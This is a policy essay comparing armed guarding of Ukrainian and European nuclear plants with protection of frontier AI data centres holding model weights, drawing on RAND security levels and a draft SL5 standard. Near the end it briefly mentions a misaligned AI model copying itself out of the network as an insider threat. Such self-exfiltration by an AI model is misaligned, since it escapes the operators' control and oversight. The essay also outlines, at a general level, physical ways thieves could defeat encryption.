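The Ukrainian National Guard was protecting the country's nuclear plants when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Russian troops took the closed Chornobyl plant on the first day and left at the end of March. On 4 March they captured Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, which they still hold.

A state sizes its response force to defeat a small group of terrorists or saboteurs, not soldiers with armoured vehicles and artillery. More guards would not necessarily have made Zaporizhzhia safer, because they might have prolonged a fight with heavy weapons around six reactors. A government that expects an invasion should therefore decide beforehand when the commander of a plant's force should stop fighting and how the operator's staff will keep the fuel cool under occupation.

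A nuclear plant remains in danger after one side has taken control of it. On 29 October 2026 a drone killed a welder from Zaporizhzhia's repair workshop, according to *Europe’s largest nuclear plant attacked as one dead and chilling warning issued* (Nunes, 2026). Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly accused each other of attacking the plant. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called any attack on nuclear staff "completely unacceptable" and asked for military restraint. The IAEA can report what it observes and appeal to both armies, but it has no force to protect the workers.

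Ukraine has since strengthened the defence of Chornobyl. In Interfax-Ukraine's *National Guard commander* (2026), Major General Oleksandr Pivnenko says the garrison has combat experience, includes a unit from the Azov Corps, is on duty around the clock and uses a growing number of drones. To protect critical infrastructure more generally, he says, the Guard is also deploying interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles where necessary and expanding its electronic intelligence, while the country builds heavy defensive structures.

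He is right that a plant operator could not do it alone. In 2025 a Russian drone damaged the shelter over Chornobyl's destroyed fourth reactor. Ukraine's prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, said in April 2026 that expert analysis pointed to a deliberate strike. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said a major overhaul would cost about €500 million. Even experienced infantry at the fence can't stop a strike like that without air defences.

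Air defence is the main military measure that helps, but its missiles are scarce in a war, and a battery beside a reactor may attract fire. The operator can make the plant less dangerous by shutting down the reactors early. By a standard approximation, the fuel in a large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off around 15 megawatts one day after shutdown, but only about 0.2 megawatts after four years. If the power or the pumps then fail, staff have much longer to restore cooling before the fuel overheats.

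All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia have been shut down since 2022, so they have had this advantage for years. But the shutdown means the plant generates no electricity during a war, and the used fuel still needs water, power and people who can safely get to work.

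## Armed protection for frontier AI data centres

A government deciding whether to post armed people at an AI data centre can follow the same steps as for a nuclear plant: establish what attackers might want, decide which attackers to plan for, work out how fast responders must arrive, and choose a force. The same kinds of force could protect either site. But an attack on a data centre does a different kind of harm, which changes how much of the protection should come from armed people.

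### What there is to steal, break or threaten

Companies train the most capable AI models in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which need a great deal of power and cooling. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the concentration of value in these buildings as unprecedented, counting the weights, algorithms and training data as well as the equipment. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the sites likely targets for China and Russia, which might steal the technology or sabotage AI systems that armies and industries rely on.

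Thieves would look for the model's weights on storage drives or, while the model is running, in the chips' memory. Saboteurs could attack the chips but might find it easier to wreck transformers or cooling equipment, which often stand outdoors. The areas containing this equipment correspond to a nuclear plant's vital areas.

Attackers could also coerce an engineer who has access to the weights. Belgian regulators feared this kind of coercion when investigators found the video of a nuclear official's movements. Guards at a data centre protect its staff only while they are at work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, therefore includes protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material in its highest security level. The report points out that foreign intelligence agents may not need threats, because they can pretend to be somebody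 else and appeal to a cause an employee already believes in, such as slowing down AI development.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Defenders can still defeat a plutonium thief by stopping the thief at the gate. Someone who copies model weights may never come near the building, and once a copy has left, police cannot recover it by retaking the site. The CNC's promise to recover what attackers seize at a nuclear site would therefore mean little for model weights, unless the thief was still carrying them on a drive.

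How long a remote theft of model weights takes depends on the speed of the connection. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more. A link of 10 gigabits per second (an illustrative figure) could carry out a terabyte in about 13 minutes. For its second-highest security level, RAND suggests hardware limits that cap the share of the weights that can leave over all connections combined, for example at 5% a year. Copying all the weights would then take 20 years. Because a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, RAND advises planners to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. A copy one-tenth the size would still take two years to extract. Such a limit delays a hacker as a strong door delays an intruder. However, the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether these limits work and how much they would hinder legitimate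 users.

A wrecked data centre releases no radioactivity. The owner loses equipment and time, and customers lose a service, which could be serious if a hospital or an army depended on it. Nuclear planners may assume that someone will attack, but the owner of a data centre can reasonably ask how likely sabotage is and what an outage would cost. The harm from stolen weights is harder to estimate, since most of it might fall on people other than the owner and would depend on what the thief did with the model.

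No treaty or licence sets a design basis threat for data centres. The nearest substitute is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI companies and security specialists. It describes operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. This helps someone designing a computer network, but it doesn't specify how many armed intruders would arrive or what they would carry, so a planner could not use it to decide whether a site needs five responders or fifty.

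An AI company's decision to adopt the draft standard is voluntary and doesn't commit any government to deal with an attack that the company can't handle. When a state licenses a nuclear plant, by contrast, it accepts the risk of such an attack.

### RAND's guards, level by level

RAND's report has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL3 should probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 most ordinary operations by leading states, and SL5 most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND's recommendations for guarding become stricter at each level:

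| Level | Guarding at the data centre |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | The normal security of a commercial cloud provider, including guards |
| SL2 | Guards admit only authorized people, and staff log visitors |
| SL3 | At least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from public areas, with frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly |
| SL4 | People and digital systems watch every access route at all times, and no one or two people can get in without further approval |
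| SL5 | Multiple armed guards at all times, no one works on the system alone, and staff inspect devices frequently, such as weekly |

RAND specifies armed guards only at SL5, even though it includes well-resourced terrorist organizations among the attackers that SL3 should stop. At a nuclear plant, the threat of terrorists alone would justify an armed response. RAND probably differs because its report is about preventing the theft of model weights. A site could meet SL3 without being ready for sabotage, such as a terrorist group trying to burn the building down.

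"Multiple armed guards" is also much less than a response force. Staffing two permanent posts would take ten or eleven employees, by the earlier calculation. RAND's list of SL5 measures does not specify a response time, an employer or a source of reinforcements. Two armed guards at a door can stop a burglar and raise the alarm, but they could not reliably defeat a trained team sent by a state.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted agreed on the lower levels but not on the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

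### What later standards add

A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues turns SL5 into detailed requirements, concentrating on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

The layout resembles the nested areas of a nuclear plant. Computers with access to the protected models are kept in "Red Zones", which are closed rooms, windowless where possible, built to American standards for handling secret intelligence. Machines that work directly with the weights are in a further "Weight Enclave". Everyone enters a Red Zone through a pair of interlocking doors that admit one authorized person at a time. At least two cleared people must always be present, as in the strategic areas at Doel, and they escort anyone without clearance.

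The draft also sets a time limit, which the IAEA does not. Responders must react to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. A working server can't be kept in a locked container, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply to much of a running data centre. But the physical security requirements don't specify armed guards, so a company could meet the time limit by sending one unarmed person, even against several armed intruders.

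The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Canada's nuclear operators also largely assess themselves, but a regulator checks their work. The draft also leaves open whether private vetting is good enough. Canadian nuclear operators have an intelligence service to help with vetting, but an AI company may not.

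One rule would create an equivalent of the nuclear convoy by requiring the company to move weights on encrypted physical media when a transfer is too large for the enclave's limited connections. If the company sent the key separately and the encryption held, a thief who stopped the vehicle carrying the drive could not read the weights. An armed escort would therefore add much less protection than it does for a shipment of plutonium.

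Other recent work pays little attention to armed responders:

- Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the American standards institute NIST, analyse the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the buildings, the systems that control power and cooling, and the staff to a related initiative.
- RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models. It concludes that builders could start now with proven technologies, which is more optimistic than the 2024 report. But the sites would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. They would run finished models, not train new ones.

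Physical protection is also a small part of data centre spending. The Security Industry Association (2025), which represents companies that sell security equipment, puts it at 5% or less of the building budget at many sites, and sometimes below 1% for major companies that build at scale. If a site cost 10 billion Canadian dollars, even 1% would be 100 million, enough to pay for the hypothetical eight-person team at Canadian nuclear rates for more than 17 years.

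The association's point about construction is more worrying. Companies often open one hall while builders are still working on the next, so guards have to control a changing crowd of contractors beside running machines. Vetting and escorting those contractors and installing strong internal doors should come before giving guards rifles.

### Burglars, cleaners and soldiers

RAND gives two examples of people entering data centres by force. In the first, reported in the press in 2007, attackers broke into a site in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. A second guard behind a locked door, with cameras and a direct line to the police, could have raised the alarm even after the attackers overpowered the first. After three earlier break-ins, the obvious remedy was for the owner to install better doors, although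 an armed team might have stopped the thieves.

The second example is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. Company guards could have done little to stop them, and fighting back could have got people killed. A foreign owner also has to consider that police or soldiers protecting its site might obey if the host government ordered them to seize it.

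Neither example involved an AI model, and two cases can't show how often such attacks happen. RAND also cites American records of more than 20,000 data breaches, almost 12% of which had some physical element. This percentage is a weak guide to the danger at a frontier data centre, because the records cover all kinds of organizations and may be based on a loose definition of "physical".

Intruders can get past an armed force without a fight, through deception or hacking. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank in London, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Guards, armed or not, would have taken them for cleaners. Activists have also hacked into hundreds of thousands of a company's security cameras. They didn't use the cameras for a burglary, but RAND warns that intruders could use such access to find blind spots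 or switch cameras off. An armed team that relies on the cameras might then never be alerted to the break-in.

RAND also expects that foreign armies could attack frontier models if they became strategically important. Armed guards would be no more use against a missile or a large drone at a data centre than at a nuclear plant. Spreading the computing over several sites would help more, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

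### Two raids on an invented data centre

The times and probabilities in this example are invented. The method is the same as in the earlier nuclear plant example, including the 30% spread in both times. After the alarm, thieves need 15 minutes in all: 6 to reach the storage room, 4 to pull out the drives and 5 to leave the site. Saboteurs need only 4 minutes to wreck the outdoor cooling or power equipment. The table shows the chance that responders arrive in time.

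| Attackers' goal | On-site team, 5 minutes | Police, 10 minutes | Police, 19 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove storage drives (15 minutes) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Disable cooling or power (4 minutes) | 0.30 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |

An on-site team would nearly always arrive in time to stop thieves but would usually arrive too late to stop saboteurs. Hiring more responders would not change this, because the problem is the four-minute timing rather than the size of the team.

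**Barriers** would help more. If a strong enclosure around the equipment delayed the saboteurs by another 5 minutes, the on-site team's chance would rise from 0.30 to 0.90. The chance for police 10 minutes away would rise from 0.03 to 0.40, so a site that relied on them would need an even longer delay.

**Spare capacity** can work as a barrier if it is far enough from the equipment it backs up. If the owner built a second cooling plant at the other end of the site, and the saboteurs needed another 11 minutes to reach and wreck it, they would need 15 minutes to stop all the cooling, the same as the thieves. Police 10 minutes away would then have a 0.82 chance of arriving before the saboteurs finished. Attackers could avoid this delay by splitting into two teams, but they would need more people and equipment.

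Spare equipment, such as a transformer, also shortens any outage that does occur, whether from sabotage or an ordinary breakdown. Suppose sabotage would otherwise cost the owner 60 million Canadian dollars in repairs and lost work. An eight-person team costs about 5.7 million a year at Canadian nuclear rates. Even if the team stopped every attack, it would pay for itself only if attacks came at least about once every ten years. With a 0.30 chance of arriving in time, and the detection, communication and neutralization figures from the nuclear example, it would stop only about one attack in five, so attacks would have to come about every two years to justify its cost.

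Encryption could reduce the theft of usable weights more than an on-site armed team. With the same figures for detection, communication and neutralization, thieves would get away with the drives in about 80% of raids if the owner relied on police 19 minutes away, and in about 33% if the owner had an armed team on site. If the owner relied on police but encrypted the drives, and thieves could read them only 5% of the time, they would get usable weights in about 4% of raids. With both encryption and an on-site team, the figure would fall below 2%.

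This calculation assumes that the thieves take the drives and leave. RAND warns that encryption alone doesn't protect a system from attackers with physical access, because they can install something that captures a password or runs when an authorized person next logs in. They may also be able to recover the keys by freezing the computer's memory. Thiergart and colleagues write that manufacturers don't design today's commercial AI chips to resist physical attack. If physical access let attackers defeat the encryption half the time, they would obtain the weights in about 40% of raids, and the armed team would be the better of the two measures.

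Someone planting a device doesn't need time to escape. If it took 7 minutes to reach a server and plug the device in, the on-site team would have a 0.78 chance of arriving in time, and the more distant police would have almost none. Even if the intruders were arrested a minute later, the owner would have to inspect every machine they could have touched. To stop this kind of attack, defenders have to deny access, as they do at a nuclear reactor. Police and good doors may be enough for a site that stores encrypted weights on idle drives, but a site that runs a highly sensitive model needs much faster responders or stronger inner walls.

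### Choosing a force

The national cases give a rough idea of what each arrangement would offer a data centre:

| | Operator's armed guards | Gendarmerie under contract | Dedicated police | Soldiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Main example** | Canada | France | United Kingdom | Belgium |
| **Arrival time** | Minutes from an on-site post | Minutes from an on-site post, with a national unit to follow | Minutes from an on-site post | Minutes once deployed |
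| **Legal powers** | Special permission to carry weapons, apparently no police powers | Police powers, including investigation | Police powers, on and around the site | Limited, under police direction |
| **Set-up time** | Years if firearms law must change, as in Sweden | About four years for twenty platoons, which replaced older units | A year to absorb four gas sites, with experienced officers | One day after the cabinet's decision |
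| **Who pays** | Operator | Operator reimburses the state | Mostly the operators | The state billed the operator for the power plants from 2016 |
| **Staying power** | Good if a regulator prevents cuts | Good while the agreement protects the posts | Good if the force can recruit | Poor, with four changes at Doel in two and a half years |

The arrival times are nearly the same, so a company shouldn't pay extra for police on grounds of speed.

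Set-up time matters more than the draft SL5 standard suggests. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but of the four types of force, only soldiers have been deployed from scratch that quickly. Belgium's police took seven years to take over its nuclear sites. A government that might want armed police at a data centre in 2029 would have to start recruiting well before then, or use soldiers as a stopgap and risk having them stay long-term.

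A country with only two frontier data centres could not spread the cost of training and equipment across many sites as France does, so it would do better to extend an existing force than to create a new one. If it has no such force, the obvious alternative is the operator's own armed guards, but only if the law allows them and an outside body tests them. AI has no nuclear-style regulator to do this testing.

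Most data centres probably need none of the four. Unarmed guards, strong doors and a rehearsed agreement with the local police would suit a site whose loss would mainly cost money. The case for armed responders is strongest at the few sites that hold model weights a government considers too dangerous to lose.

### British, French and European law

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. The status gives the sector closer contact with government and the security agencies, and help coordinating the response to a serious incident. It doesn't give anyone a right to armed police or oblige a company to pay for them.

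The power to send the CNC to an AI data centre would have to come from the Energy Act 2023, which already covers its work at the gas terminals. Neither that work nor the designation of data centres settles whether a particular site would qualify. The designation would probably help, because the government has already accepted that the country depends on data centres. But a site that trains models may supply no essential service, in which case its owner would have to base the argument on the danger of theft rather than of a shutdown.

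A data centre with sensitive weights would also need its armed police to commit to denying attackers access, which the Civil Nuclear Constabulary doesn't promise at the gas sites. The data centre's contract would therefore have to be closer to the nuclear one, with more officers and higher costs.

Someone in government would have to manage that contract. A unit in the energy department makes sure that the CNC delivers the gas service as agreed, but the technology department is responsible for data centres. The CNC's plan for 2026/27 lists gas sites and ferries but no data centre, and it includes a review of the non-nuclear work after its first full year. That review would be a sensible time to decide whether the force, which is short of recruits, could take on another kind of site.

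The French government has long designated "operators of vital importance" under the defence code. These operators must protect their most important sites at their own expense, and the prefect prepares a plan for outside help. The system resembles the British designation but imposes firmer duties. Designation doesn't automatically bring a gendarmerie platoon. The nuclear platoons operate under separate orders and the agreement with EDF, so the state could probably create one for a data centre in the same way if the owner agreed to pay.

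The European Union has no equivalent of the CNC. Its 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers digital infrastructure but exempts it from the main duties on physical resilience. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires data centre providers to protect the physical surroundings of their systems. However, its preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes, which might leave out an AI developer training models in its own building. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so each government would have to supply any armed force under its own law.

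### Are armed responders worth it?

One argument against armed protection is that most of the likely attackers would come through the network or recruit an employee, and neither route requires getting past an armed guard. A later RAND report adds that the know-how behind AI progress is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so no building can contain it. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned AI model that might copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider. Money spent on armed responders could instead pay for output limits, two-person rules and better vetting, which work against more of these threats.

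Arming guards also creates risks. A burglary could become a gunfight, and guards trained to stop terrorists could confront people protesting against a data centre's demand for power or water. Deciding when to fire is already hard at a nuclear plant, and shooting someone to stop them breaking a cooling unit would be much harder to justify if nobody's life depended on the unit. Local residents may be less willing to accept armed police guarding a company's software than a nuclear plant.

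These objections are convincing for the great majority of data centres, and for sabotage, which barriers and spare equipment handle more cheaply, but they are weaker for the theft of the most sensitive weights. RAND argues that strong protection against one route does not make up for weakness in another. As companies limit what can leave through the network, physically breaking in becomes more attractive. A state could reduce its own risk by anonymously hiring local criminals, at least where the building is easy to enter. An armed team costs a few million a year, which is little compared with the value of the model and the harm its theft might do.

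A government that finds this persuasive should still start with detection, inner walls and encryption, because armed responders depend on all three. It should also describe the attackers the site must be defended against before it allows weapons there. Otherwise, the company could not work out how many responders it needs, and nobody could test whether they were good enough.
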